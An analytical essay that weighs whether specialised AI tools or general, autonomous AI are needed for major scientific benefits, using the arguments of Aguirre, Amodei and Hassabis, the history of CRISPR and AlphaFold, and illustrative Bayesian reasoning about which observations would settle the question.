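# Observations that could settle whether general AI is needed for major scientific benefits

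## What do the two sides claim, and what do they mean by "general" and "needed"?

Scientists already use artificial intelligence to predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather and search for new materials. Many people expect much larger benefits to follow, such as cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, but they disagree about what kind of AI those benefits require. People who hold the narrow-sufficiency view think that specialised systems, used by human scientists, can deliver most of them. People who hold the general-necessity view think that the largest benefits, or at least their arrival within a lifetime, require general AI that does the research itself. The disagreement matters for policy because some people who fear general AI want governments to stop companies from building it, and how much science and medicine would lose as a result depends on which view is right.

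### The kinds of AI in question

A specialised (or narrow) system is built and trained for one kind of task. The standard example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built to predict protein structures. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, explained the difficulty of predicting that shape in a published conversation with a Google colleague, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). An average protein could take roughly 10<sup>300</sup> different shapes, and checking them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe.

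AlphaFold avoids this problem by learning from examples. Structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures over thirty or forty years, using expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. From those structures, AlphaFold learned which sequences go with which shapes, so it needs to search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. It proposes a structure for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. Over about a year, the team ran it on all 200 million known proteins and put the results in a free public database. The version they used, AlphaFold 2, predicts the static structure of one protein. AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of biological molecules interact, but neither version can plan an experiment or read a paper.

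A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task across fields. Most are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes that engineers must retrain a narrow system for each new task, whereas a general-purpose one can do many things its makers never trained it for.

An AI system's breadth is separate from its independence. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and tools. The same language model can just answer a chemist's question, or work as an agent if someone gives it a goal, a web browser and a budget. An autonomous AI scientist is an agent, or a team of them, that chooses hypotheses, runs or orders experiments and interprets the results with little human direction. In a mixed system, a general-purpose model directs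 specialised tools, such as AlphaFold for predicting a protein's shape.

General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means roughly AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. The field has not agreed on a more exact definition. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, a standard that no individual human meets. Hassabis requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, including the ability to propose a worthwhile new hypothesis. He suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. OpenAI's charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization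 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, tabulated seven definitions and found fault with all of them.

Different definitions of general AI can lead to opposite conclusions about the same discovery. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, executives suggested that the release might mark the arrival of AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the same briefing in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In October, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was still two to three years away, the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*. If a team had used Astra to find a new antibiotic that autumn, general AI would have helped to find it under Brockman's looser usage, but under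 Hassabis's definition the discovery would be evidence that science can manage without general AI.

### The case that tools are enough

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wants governments to keep companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of his essay on the website Keep The Future Human, he writes that by forgoing such AI "we may lose surprisingly little".

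Aguirre argues that people have barely begun to exploit existing AI, and that many of the most capable systems, in scientific prediction as in game-playing, are narrow ones that outperform humans at their own tasks. He also argues that science has enough scientists. Nuclear physics, for example, needs better instruments for its physicists rather than an artificial physicist, and he thinks the same is true for biologists and chemists. He claims that tools can yield "(almost) everything" that humanity wants, but he concedes that immortality and the cure for all diseases will take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost." He does not estimate how much longer, so his claim is consistent with a delay of five years or fifty, though fifty would be far worse. He still held this position in May 2026, when he appeared on a Future of Life Institute podcast titled *Why We Should Build AI Tools,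 Not AI Replacements* (2026).

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, reach a compatible conclusion by a different argument. They start from the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best on every problem. A method does well on one class of problems because its assumptions fit that class. They also argue that a system that divides its computing capacity among many unrelated tasks has less for each, and that training on one task can worsen performance on another, an effect known as negative transfer. Their prime example is AlphaFold, whose designers chose the training data and architecture for a single scientific task, and whose accuracy set a new standard. They conclude that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be handled by separate AI systems.

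The theorem supports this case less than it appears to. It covers every conceivable problem, including countless ones with no pattern, while scientists work on problems from one physical world that share much of their structure. Hassabis accepts the theorem and still calls the human brain extremely general. The argument from scarcity is stronger, but the paper acknowledges that a broad system could match a specialist if it contained its own specialists and sent each question to the right one. Some large models, it notes, already work this way.

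They propose building "superhuman adaptable intelligence", AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to do useful tasks humans cannot, so they do not want AI to stay narrow either. Their advice is about how to build very capable machines. Unlike Aguirre's, it does not imply that people should keep the important decisions, and it would do little to reassure someone worried about general AI.

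### The case that the largest benefits need general AI

The fullest statement of the other view is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and instead describes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a remote worker can do with a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

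Amodei asks biologists to picture AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or by instructing human staff, and invents new methods of measurement. He guesses that AI of this kind could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He distinguishes it from "merely a tool to analyze data", which he thinks is what biologists who doubt the value of AI have in mind, and which can only be as good as its data.

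The guess depends on Amodei's reading of history. He thinks a small number of discoveries drive most of biology, and that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that talent is scarce. Discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. The example is good, but it supports less than Amodei wants it to. It suggests that someone with wide reading and imagination could have connected two pieces of knowledge earlier, without also running the laboratory. A system that only answered questions might have been enough.

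Amodei's essay also cites AlphaFold, as proof that AI can beat decades of careful human modelling, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain", and as a sign that a broader system could do more. The other side cites it as an example of what narrow tools will keep delivering, so AlphaFold's success can't decide between the two views.

Hassabis is harder to place because he has expressed views that Aguirre could mostly accept. In the conversation with Manyika, he said that "for the next decade or so" people should think of AI as an amazing tool for scientists. Human experts would supply the conjectures and hypotheses, and the tools would make those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. Only later might AI become something like a collaborator. He thought that asking the right question was the hardest part of science and that the AI of the time could not do it.

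But Hassabis has always wanted to build general AI and then use it for science. He repeated the plan to the Wall Street Journal in October 2026, as 澎湃新闻 reported: solve intelligence, then solve everything else. He hopes to sit down with an AGI system and some great human scientists to work out the next level of physics. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since a decade of tools would extend well beyond the arrival of AGI in two or three years. Perhaps he expects the AGI to serve as a tool at first, or has shortened his timetable without revisiting the rest. His colleague Pushmeet Kohli, who oversees science at Google DeepMind, describes a transition from systems like AlphaFold towards agents that generate their own hypotheses.

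Others hold a bottleneck view, that data, experiments, clinical trials and institutions limit progress more than intelligence does. *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, published by Transformer, notes that cancer researchers lack data comparable to the stored protein structures behind AlphaFold. The physician Emilia Javorsky makes a similar argument in an essay that the Center for Humane Technology discusses in *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*.

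### "Narrow" and "non-autonomous" are different lines

Aguirre and Amodei directly disagree about whether to build general AI, but they partly talk past each other about what science needs, because some of the tools Aguirre would permit are general. He expects "huge utility" from smart, general, passive "oracles", by which he means systems that answer questions in any field and take no action. He would also allow general systems at human level, and combinations of components that are together highly general and highly capable, provided that people can strictly control them. He objects to a single system that is broad, highly capable and independent all at once.

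| System | Range of tasks | Acts independently? | Under Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | One kind | No | Allowed |
| Auction-bidding bot | One kind | Yes | Allowed |
| "Oracle" that answers questions in any field | Broad | No | Allowed, with great care as its ability grows |
| Human-level general model with guaranteed limits on its actions | Broad | Partly | Allowed, with the guarantees |
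| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Broad | Yes | Barred |

A language model might read the whole literature on Alzheimer's disease and suggest a neglected drug target, which a university laboratory then tests over several years. If the drug works, Aguirre can cite the result as support, because people chose to pursue the idea and did the experiments. Someone who thinks general AI is needed can cite it too, since no specialised system would have read across so many fields. The result would clearly count against only the view that narrow systems in the strict sense are enough, and it is not obvious that Aguirre holds that view.

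The dispute therefore combines two questions. One is whether a given benefit requires breadth, meaning a single system that can draw on many fields. The other is whether it requires autonomy, meaning a system that decides for itself what to do next. Evidence can bear on one question but not the other. For example, a specialised system that beats every language model at designing antibodies is evidence against the need for breadth, but has no bearing on autonomy. If a language model produces excellent hypotheses only when an expert steers it, that suggests that breadth helps and that autonomy, so far, does not.

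Amodei and Aguirre do disagree about autonomy. People might do the bench work in both accounts, but Amodei's virtual biologist would tell them which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. Aguirre wants humans "deeply and centrally involved", with no key decision delegated to the AI.

### Three meanings of "needed"

"Science needs general AI" can mean that without it, some benefits would be impossible, much slower to arrive, or much more expensive. People shift between these claims, but each requires different evidence.

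The strongest claim, that some problems cannot be solved without general AI, has the fewest defenders. Amodei does not make it about medicine. He forecasts that AI will speed up progress that human biologists would otherwise make over 50 to 100 years, which assumes they would make it without AI. The claim has more appeal in fundamental physics, where Hassabis sees little progress on the deepest questions in fifty years, though the cause might be a shortage of data rather than of intelligence. The claim is also hard to test. Solving a problem without general AI would refute it for that problem, but no number of failures could establish it, because the next attempt might work.

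Most of the real disagreement is about speed. Here the two sides agree on the direction, since Aguirre grants that cures will take longer without general AI. They differ on how much longer, and that depends heavily on something neither of them estimates, namely how far specialised tools would speed up research by themselves. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much turns on it. Take a treatment that researchers without any AI would reach in 60 years. At the tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects from powerful AI, it arrives in 6. If specialised tools tripled the pace of research, it would arrive in 20 years, a delay of 14. If they raised the pace by only a quarter, it would arrive in 48, a delay of 42. Somebody aged 40 today would get the treatment at 46, at 60 or at 88. (The comparison also flatters general AI, by assuming that it is available on the first day.)

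Hassabis guesses that tools could make human experts ten or a hundred times more efficient, which equals or exceeds the acceleration that Amodei expects only from the virtual biologist. The two figures measure different things, because a scientist who analyses data ten times faster still waits the same number of weeks for the cells to grow, and a whole field speeds up by much less than its fastest step. Even so, anyone who believed that Hassabis's figure applied to the entire research process would have little reason to hold the general-necessity view.

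The claim about cost gets the least attention, and it could favour either side. Aguirre thinks engineers could probably train a narrow system to do nearly any well-defined human task better than a person can. But each system needs its own data, measure of success and team. AlphaFold, for example, drew on decades of other people's laboratory work. If medicine requires a thousand such systems, the total cost may be so high that most never get built, and a general system that could learn each task without a new project would be very valuable. Goldfeder and colleagues argue instead that, with limited resources, money and computing power achieve more when spent on specialist systems than on a machine meant to do everything. Comparing what each approach spends per useful result could in principle settle the question.

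### What counts as a major benefit

Both sides also need to mean the same thing by a benefit. Here is a working definition: a major scientific benefit is a large, measurable improvement in people's lives that follows from new scientific knowledge and that has reached the people concerned. "Large" needs a threshold, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The following would be reasonable ones, offered as illustrations:

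- a treatment or vaccine that averts at least 100,000 deaths a year worldwide;
- a new class of treatment, meaning one that works in a way no approved treatment did before, for a disease that doctors could not previously treat well;
- the elimination of a serious disease from a large country;
- a tenfold fall in the price of something important, such as clean energy.

Messenger RNA vaccines against COVID-19 pass easily, as do CAR-T therapies, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogram them to attack a cancer. Amodei cites both as examples of important advances. By his account, the average new cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects. Such a drug would fail unless it also opened a new class, whether a chemist, a specialised system or a general AI had designed it.

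The definition excludes some achievements that scientists rightly admire. Hassabis uses the term "root node" for problems whose solution opens new branches of research, and protein structure prediction was one. Solving such a problem is an enabling discovery, which becomes a major benefit only when something developed from it reaches patients or the public. The same rule has to apply to general AI, so if it proves a famous conjecture or discovers a new enzyme, that is also an enabling discovery. Otherwise each side will count its own enabling discoveries as benefits and dismiss the other's as promises.

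A strict standard means a longer wait for an answer, because a drug can spend years in trials after the scientific work is finished. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis's team spun out of DeepMind in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into medicines, had raised about $2.7 billion from outside investors by 2026, according to 澎湃新闻. It planned to submit its first application for a human trial by the end of that year. Five years after the public release of AlphaFold's predictions, the best-funded attempt to make drugs from it had not yet tested one in a patient.

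## Which observations would count against each side?

An observation helps settle a dispute only if one side expected it more than the other did. Both sides expect more successes like AlphaFold, so another one would change few minds.

Bensinger, Arnold and gjm, in a glossary entry on the AI Alignment Forum, define a crux for a belief as a second belief that, if reversed, would also shift the first a lot. Two people on opposite sides of a dispute can share a crux. *Double Crux*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One thinks it has crocodiles and the other thinks it doesn't, and either would switch sides if persuaded about the crocodiles.

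The closest thing to a shared crux here is a question about speed: how much sooner would major benefits arrive if general AI did the research than if experts used specialised tools? The answer might settle the argument about science without settling the argument about policy. Aguirre writes on Keep The Future Human that even if general AI had some enormous upside that tools could not match, people could wait until someone knew how to build it safely, and "almost everyone" would still benefit. (The "almost" leaves out people who die while waiting.)

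### How far an observation should move someone

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly someone favours one view over the other before the observation, and the posterior odds are how strongly they should favour it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

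Suppose someone gives the narrow-sufficiency and general-necessity views even odds, and then a specialised system does for another branch of biology what AlphaFold did for protein structures. Suppose also, with numbers invented for illustration, that this had a probability of 0.9 on the narrow-sufficiency view and 0.8 on the general-necessity view, whose supporters also recognise AlphaFold's success. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so the posterior odds are 1.125 to 1, and confidence in narrow sufficiency rises from 50% to about 53%.

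Suppose scientists produce a major new class of treatment without general AI. If this had a probability of 0.5 on the narrow-sufficiency view and 0.1 on the other, the likelihood ratio is 5, and confidence in the narrow-sufficiency view rises from 50% to about 83%.

The failure of an expected event can be more informative than the event. The probability that no second AlphaFold appears would be 0.1 if narrow AI is enough and 0.2 if it isn't, so that outcome would lower confidence that narrow AI is enough from 50% to 33%. Small successes can also add up, since each one multiplies the odds again. Six AlphaFold-like successes would raise confidence from 50% to about 67%, but only if each were a separate test, and six systems trained on the same protein database are closer to one test than to six.

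### Amodei's claim about the rate of discovery

The most testable number in the dispute is Amodei's estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year. He says these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are ways to measure living things or intervene in them. His examples include CRISPR, advanced microscopes, cheap genome sequencing and optogenetics, which lets scientists make a neuron fire by shining a light on it. He thinks the rate could rise tenfold or more with many more talented, creative researchers, and he expects powerful AI to have the same effect.

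He gives two reasons besides CRISPR's long delay and the people who each make several major discoveries. Successful projects often start as scrappy afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. And many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them at the same time. He believes hundreds of discoveries are waiting to be made. He limits his estimate to tenfold because experiments and new equipment take time, and researchers need several attempts to learn things they cannot deduce.

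At the current rate, biologists would make about five major discoveries in five years, and at ten times that rate, about 50. A count near 50 in the five years after powerful AI arrives would confirm the claim, and a count of five to ten would refute it.

Even one year's count of major discoveries would be informative. Suppose, as a simplification, that they arrive independently at a steady average rate. Then seeing *k* discoveries in a year multiplies the odds that the rate is ten a year rather than one by 10<sup>*k*</sup> × *e*<sup>−9</sup>. Three discoveries would favour the lower rate by about eight to one, five would favour the higher rate by about twelve to one, and four would barely distinguish between them. But four a year, sustained for several years, would suggest a rate of about four, which specialised tools might plausibly achieve without general AI.

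Anyone counting discoveries therefore also has to record which AI systems contributed. If biologists made ten major discoveries a year using only specialised systems, Amodei would be right about how much there was to discover but wrong that discovering it required general AI.

Any test also needs a way to decide what counts as a major discovery, and prize committees are too slow. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) found that waits of more than 20 years between a discovery and its prize were becoming more frequent in every field. Adoption by other laboratories is a faster signal. After Feng Zhang's team published its method for editing mammalian genes with CRISPR in January 2013, a nonprofit supplier handled more than 25,000 requests for the materials in three years. A panel could count a technique as a major discovery once its adoption passes a fixed level. Anthropic said its Claude agents had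 found CRISPR-like enzymes in September 2026. The enzymes' function was then unknown, and they would not yet qualify.

Amodei's timeline starts when powerful AI arrives, which he wrote in 2024 could happen as early as 2026. Unless the two sides agree on a test for its arrival, a low count will leave them arguing about whether the timeline has started.

### Was intelligence the missing factor?

A discovery might come late because nobody was clever enough to make it sooner, or because something else was missing. Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR. The geneticist Eric Lander reconstructed its history in *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), using papers, interviews and journals' rejection letters.

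CRISPR sequences consist of short repeats of DNA separated by "spacers". The spacers turned out to be fragments of viruses that had attacked the bacterium's ancestors, and the bacterium uses them to recognise the same viruses again.

| Period | What researchers did | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–2003 | Noticed the repeats, then found that spacers matched viruses | Too few known DNA sequences to compare; few people looking |
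| 2003–2005 | Published the explanation | Rejections by journals |
| 2005–2008 | Confirmed it in bacteria used to make yogurt; proposed using CRISPR to edit genes | Experiments |
| 2008–2012 | Found a missing component, then made the system work in test tubes and human cells | Experiments, and a new method of sequencing |

Amodei says it took 25 years for people to realise they could use CRISPR for editing. But the researchers Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer proposed this in 2008, only three years after the first papers explaining what CRISPR does. Most of the earlier delay came before anyone knew its function. Francisco Mojica, the Spanish microbiologist who worked it out, had already searched for matches to the spacers and found nothing. He succeeded in August 2003 because other scientists had since added more sequences to the databases.

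Greater intelligence might not have helped much with that search, but more persistence would have. Mojica copied out each spacer with a word processor and pasted it into BLAST, a program that looks for similar sequences. A very narrow program, a script that repeated the search every week, would have found the match soon after the relevant virus entered the database. Someone could measure how much time the script would have saved by restoring the databases from each earlier year and rerunning the search. The result would support Amodei if a convincing match appeared in the 1996 data, but not if the first one appeared in the 2003 data.

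The later stages also needed laboratory work. Zhang got CRISPR to work weakly in human cells by April 2011 and spent the next year improving it. His first version of the cutting protein clumped in one part of the cell's nucleus, so he tried others until he found one that spread out properly. Probably no one could have predicted that from the literature.

Still, some of the history favours Amodei. According to Lander, as summarised by the Boston radio station WBUR (2016), the discoveries of the repeats, their function and the missing component all began with exploring data rather than with bench experiments. An AI system could have explored that data. Better judgement at the journals would also have saved 18 months.

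Vence (2016), in *"Heroes of CRISPR" Disputed*, reported that Lander's article did not disclose his conflict of interest as director of the Broad Institute, which was fighting over CRISPR patents. But other accounts support the points relevant here. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* describes the same search and rejections, and *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants* attributes the long mystery around CRISPR to a lack of sequence data.

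In 2005, three groups independently published the link between CRISPR spacers and foreign DNA, and in 2012 several teams raced to make CRISPR cut DNA in human cells. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such simultaneous discoveries were normal, because a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once enough knowledge has accumulated. *What's in a name?*, an article about a rediscovered idea in biochemistry, contrasts this with the psychologist Dean Simonton's view that exceptional people make some discoveries long before their time. One more genius would add less to science the more often separate groups make the same discovery at about the same time.

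In *Predictable serendipity*, Alexander Krauss (2026) examined more than 750 major discoveries and found that the seemingly lucky ones usually followed soon after a powerful new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. Amodei would accept much of this, since most of his examples are tools. The question then becomes whether general AI would build new tools faster than people do. Amodei hopes it would, and mentions better versions of AlphaFold among the things it might design.

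The claim that hundreds of discoveries are waiting can be checked against how long past inventions waited. In a steady state, the number waiting equals the rate at which people make discoveries multiplied by the average wait. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes an analysis of when inventions first became feasible. Of 60 inventions from after 1900, three-quarters appeared within ten years of becoming feasible and all within fifty, so the average wait was at most 20 years. If biology is similar, one major discovery a year implies a backlog of about 20 at most. A tenfold rate would use that up in roughly two years, after which progress would depend on how quickly new discoveries became possible. The estimate misses anything people still have not thought of, which might be what powerful AI is best at finding. But the delays Amodei cites are too short to imply a backlog of hundreds.

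The evidence for Amodei's other reasons is mixed. Zhang contributed to two items on Amodei's list, since he helped to develop optogenetics before he worked on CRISPR. That suggests skill matters, although successful scientists also get more money, better students and earlier access to new instruments. Mojica's project was scrappy, as Amodei's argument would predict, since he turned to computer searches because his university had little laboratory space. But he relied on databases that many other laboratories had filled at great expense. CRISPR also depended on genome sequencing, another item on the list, so at least some of the major discoveries have to come after others.

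### What narrow sufficiency should lead people to expect

Aguirre gives no comparable number. He writes that biologists, medical researchers and chemists will use powerful tools "to enormous gain", and that AI can bring out the genius of millions of people. Anyone who wants to test these claims has to work out what we would observe if they were true.

If he is right, specialised successes should keep coming, including some in fields that lacked a dataset comparable to the 150,000 protein structures used to train AlphaFold. As an illustration, a reasonable threshold would be three such fields by the end of 2031, each with a specialised system that most of its leading laboratories use. A field would still count if a team first built an instrument to collect the missing data, because people can do that without general AI. If every success came from a field that already had a large, clean dataset,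 "almost everything" would start to look exaggerated.

If Aguirre is right, general agents should also add little to what experts achieve with specialised tools. His remark that nuclear physics already has its physicists assumes that adding artificial ones would not help much. A funder could test this by randomly assigning similar research problems to three kinds of team. One would have experts and specialised tools, another would also have a general-purpose model that only answers questions, and the third would have an agent that plans the work and orders experiments. If the teams with the agent made many more confirmed findings than the rest, that would count against Aguirre's view. His view would survive if the question-answering model accounted for nearly all of the gain, since he would allow such "oracles".

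The result would depend on how good the agents were. Amodei's claim concerns a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, so a weaker agent's failure would be only slight evidence against it, while its success would count strongly against the view that narrow AI is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an existing agent has a 0.8 probability of failing a demanding research test if narrow AI is enough and a 0.6 probability if general AI is needed. Someone who starts at 50% would move only to 57% for narrow AI after a failure, but to 67% for general AI after a success.

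### Candidate observations

The likelihood ratios here are illustrative guesses, and each assumes that the observation is accurate.

| Kind | Observation | Favours | How strongly | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Scientists using only specialised AI produce a new class of treatment that works in large trials | Narrow sufficiency | Strongly (5 to 1) | They would have found it without AI, or a general-purpose model helped and got no credit |
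| Benchmark | General agents beat experts with specialised tools at predicting the results of experiments that nobody has yet run | General necessity | Moderately (2 to 1) | Prediction is a small part of research, and better forecasts may not produce treatments |
| Attribution study | Teams randomly given a general agent, besides their specialised tools, make twice as many confirmed findings | General necessity | Moderately to strongly (3 to 1) | The agent mainly saved time on coding and reading, which a model without autonomy could also do |
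| Failure of an AI scientist | A well-funded agent works for a year and produces nothing that experts accept | Narrow sufficiency | Weakly (1.3 to 1) | The agent was far from general AI, or the laboratory let it down |

The laboratory explanation is a real possibility. *Levers for Biological Progress* (Niko McCarty, 2024), a reply to Amodei, quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. One of Rodriques's projects kept failing, and it took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. Rodriques thinks that a robot would need to notice the oily residue in the dish to work without people. An agent that failed for such a reason might still have had excellent ideas.

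Doubts about a study's honesty weaken it as evidence. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had "no confidence" in the data behind Aidan Toner-Rodgers's 2024 paper on AI and research. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025) had cited the paper, and the editors had to mark every reference to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest study would find a large effect of general agents with probability 0.6 on the general-necessity view and 0.2 on the other, a ratio of 3. If there is an even chance that the author would report a large effect regardless of the result, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.6, and the ratio falls to about 1.3.

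### Why a lack of benefits is hard to interpret

Suppose that by 2031 nobody has used AI to produce a major new class of treatment. People who think general AI is necessary could say that specialised tools were never going to be enough. Supporters of specialised tools could say that the drugs are still in trials. People who think slow experiments are the bottleneck could say that neither kind of AI was ever going to help much. McCarty thinks the speed of experiments is probably the greatest constraint on biology. Inserting DNA into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day.

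Including the bottleneck view changes the calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the three views start out equally likely, and that the probability of seeing no new treatment class is 0.5 on the narrow-sufficiency view, 0.9 on the general-necessity view and 0.95 on the bottleneck view. If no new class appears, the probabilities of the views become about 21%, 38% and 40%, respectively. This result counts against narrow sufficiency, but it barely changes the relative probability of the other two views, which have opposite implications for whether general AI is worth building.

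A lack of benefits becomes more informative once people agree on when the benefits should have appeared. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly when drugs barely work. He thinks a very effective drug could get through in about a year, and notes that regulators approved COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. So if powerful AI had existed for five years and no exceptional drug had entered trials, he could not easily blame the regulators. The wait would be much longer for other benefits, and he concedes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan, people might not know it within the decade.

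### When specialised programmes lose their funding

The two approaches can be compared only if somebody keeps trying both. If companies and governments move their money from specialised programmes to general models, the specialised approach will produce fewer successes even if it was working well. Kohli has already described Google DeepMind's scientific work as moving from systems like AlphaFold towards agents. A laboratory that completes such a move may never learn what its next specialised system would have achieved.

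The resulting record can be misleading. Suppose that funders spend $900 million on general systems and $100 million on specialised ones, and that both approaches produce, on average, one major discovery for every $450 million. The general systems should make about two discoveries, while the specialised systems have about an 80% chance of making none. If a newspaper accurately reported two discoveries from general systems and none from specialised ones, many readers would conclude that general AI was better, although the two approaches were equally productive per dollar.

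Counting discoveries per dollar helps, but it cannot show what a closed programme would have found. Statisticians who run medical trials face a similar problem when patients move away. They record how long those patients took part, rather than counting them as dead, and allow for the possibility that some left because they were getting worse. Funders could similarly publish what each programme had spent and achieved when it closed, and whether it closed because its results were poor or because a general model looked more exciting. Better still, they could reserve a share of problems for specialised teams, choose those problems by lottery and guarantee funding for long enough to see results.

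Aguirre's proposal would create the opposite gap in the evidence. If governments barred general AI, people might learn that specialised tools could eventually prevent Alzheimer's disease, but not how many years earlier general AI could have done it.

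## Which scientific problems can a specialised system solve?

Whether other specialised systems can repeat AlphaFold's success depends on how unusual its problem was. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) writes that protein folding had "all the right ingredients" for AI: an enormous number of possible structures, a clear and measurable goal, and plenty of training data. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) give more weight to the structural biologists who had spent decades organising themselves around the problem before DeepMind took it up.

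### What AlphaFold had to work with

AlphaFold had a precise target, since anyone could measure how far each predicted atom was from its position in the real structure. A protein's sequence also contains most of the information needed to predict its shape. If proteins with the same sequence folded at random, no amount of training data would have helped.

The training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and now has more than 230,000. Its curators check each entry and keep to a standard format. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Suhas Mahesh, a materials scientist at the philanthropic venture Schmidt Sciences, discuss the archive in an essay for MIT Technology Review. Schmidt and Mahesh (2026), in *AI for science needs reasoning, not just data*, say that it held roughly 170,000 structures for DeepMind to use,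 and that assembling it took 53 years and about $21 billion of experimental work. That is around $120,000 per structure. (The 53 years must run to 2024, four years after AlphaFold 2's success, so the totals may slightly overstate what DeepMind started with.)

AlphaFold also learned from millions of protein sequences whose structures nobody had measured. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other. Comparing related proteins from many species therefore gives clues about which parts are close together.

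Finally, the field had a blind test. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis launched the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994. Every two years, teams predict structures that laboratories have not yet released, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. The first AlphaFold beat its rivals in 2018, but Kohli says it was not accurate enough to be scientifically useful. His team redesigned it, and at the 2020 contest AlphaFold 2 predicted structures to atomic accuracy. Without a test of this kind, the team might have assumed that outperforming its rivals meant it had solved the problem.

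These conditions suggest a checklist that anyone could apply to a problem before starting work on it:

- Can scientists state exactly what goes in, what should come out and how to score it?
- Do the inputs largely determine the answer?
- Is there a large public dataset, with everything in it measured in a consistent way?
- Can people check predictions against results that nobody has seen, cheaply and often?

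Channing and Ghosh's list of traits that suit a problem to AI is similar, but it also includes having a simulation that can generate extra examples. A good simulation can make up for a shortage of experiments. Channing and Ghosh cite work in which a model trained first on 10 million simulated materials needed only 50 experimental samples to reach 90% accuracy.

Much of the difference between fields comes from how hard it is to check a candidate solution. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics a computer can often verify a candidate immediately and at negligible cost, so AI systems can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result is only partly informative.

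### Six problems against the checklist

The entries in this table are judgements, and a specialist might dispute some of them.

| Problem | Precise target? | Inputs determine the answer? | Large, consistent public data? | Time to check a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Yes | Largely | Yes | Months |
| Next week's weather | Yes | Largely | Yes | Days |
| Effect of a DNA change on a gene | Yes | Largely | Yes, for many cell types | Weeks |
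| Drug toxicity in people | No, there are many kinds of harm | Partly; dose and patient matter | No, companies hold much of it | Years |
| Behaviour of a whole cell | Not yet | Unknown | No | Days to weeks per experiment |
| New materials | Yes for stability, no for usefulness | Largely, for stability | Yes for stability | Fast by calculation, slow in a laboratory |

Weather forecasting is well suited to a specialised system because weather services have recorded temperature, pressure and wind for decades and can check every forecast within days. Channing and Ghosh report that Google's NeuralGCM matched the 10-to-15-day forecasts of traditional models with far less computing. NVIDIA's StormCast, which adds fine detail to coarse atmospheric data, was 1,000 times faster than the conventional method and used 3,000 times less energy. Both results mainly reduce the cost of forecasting, which could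 still save lives in countries that cannot afford a supercomputer.

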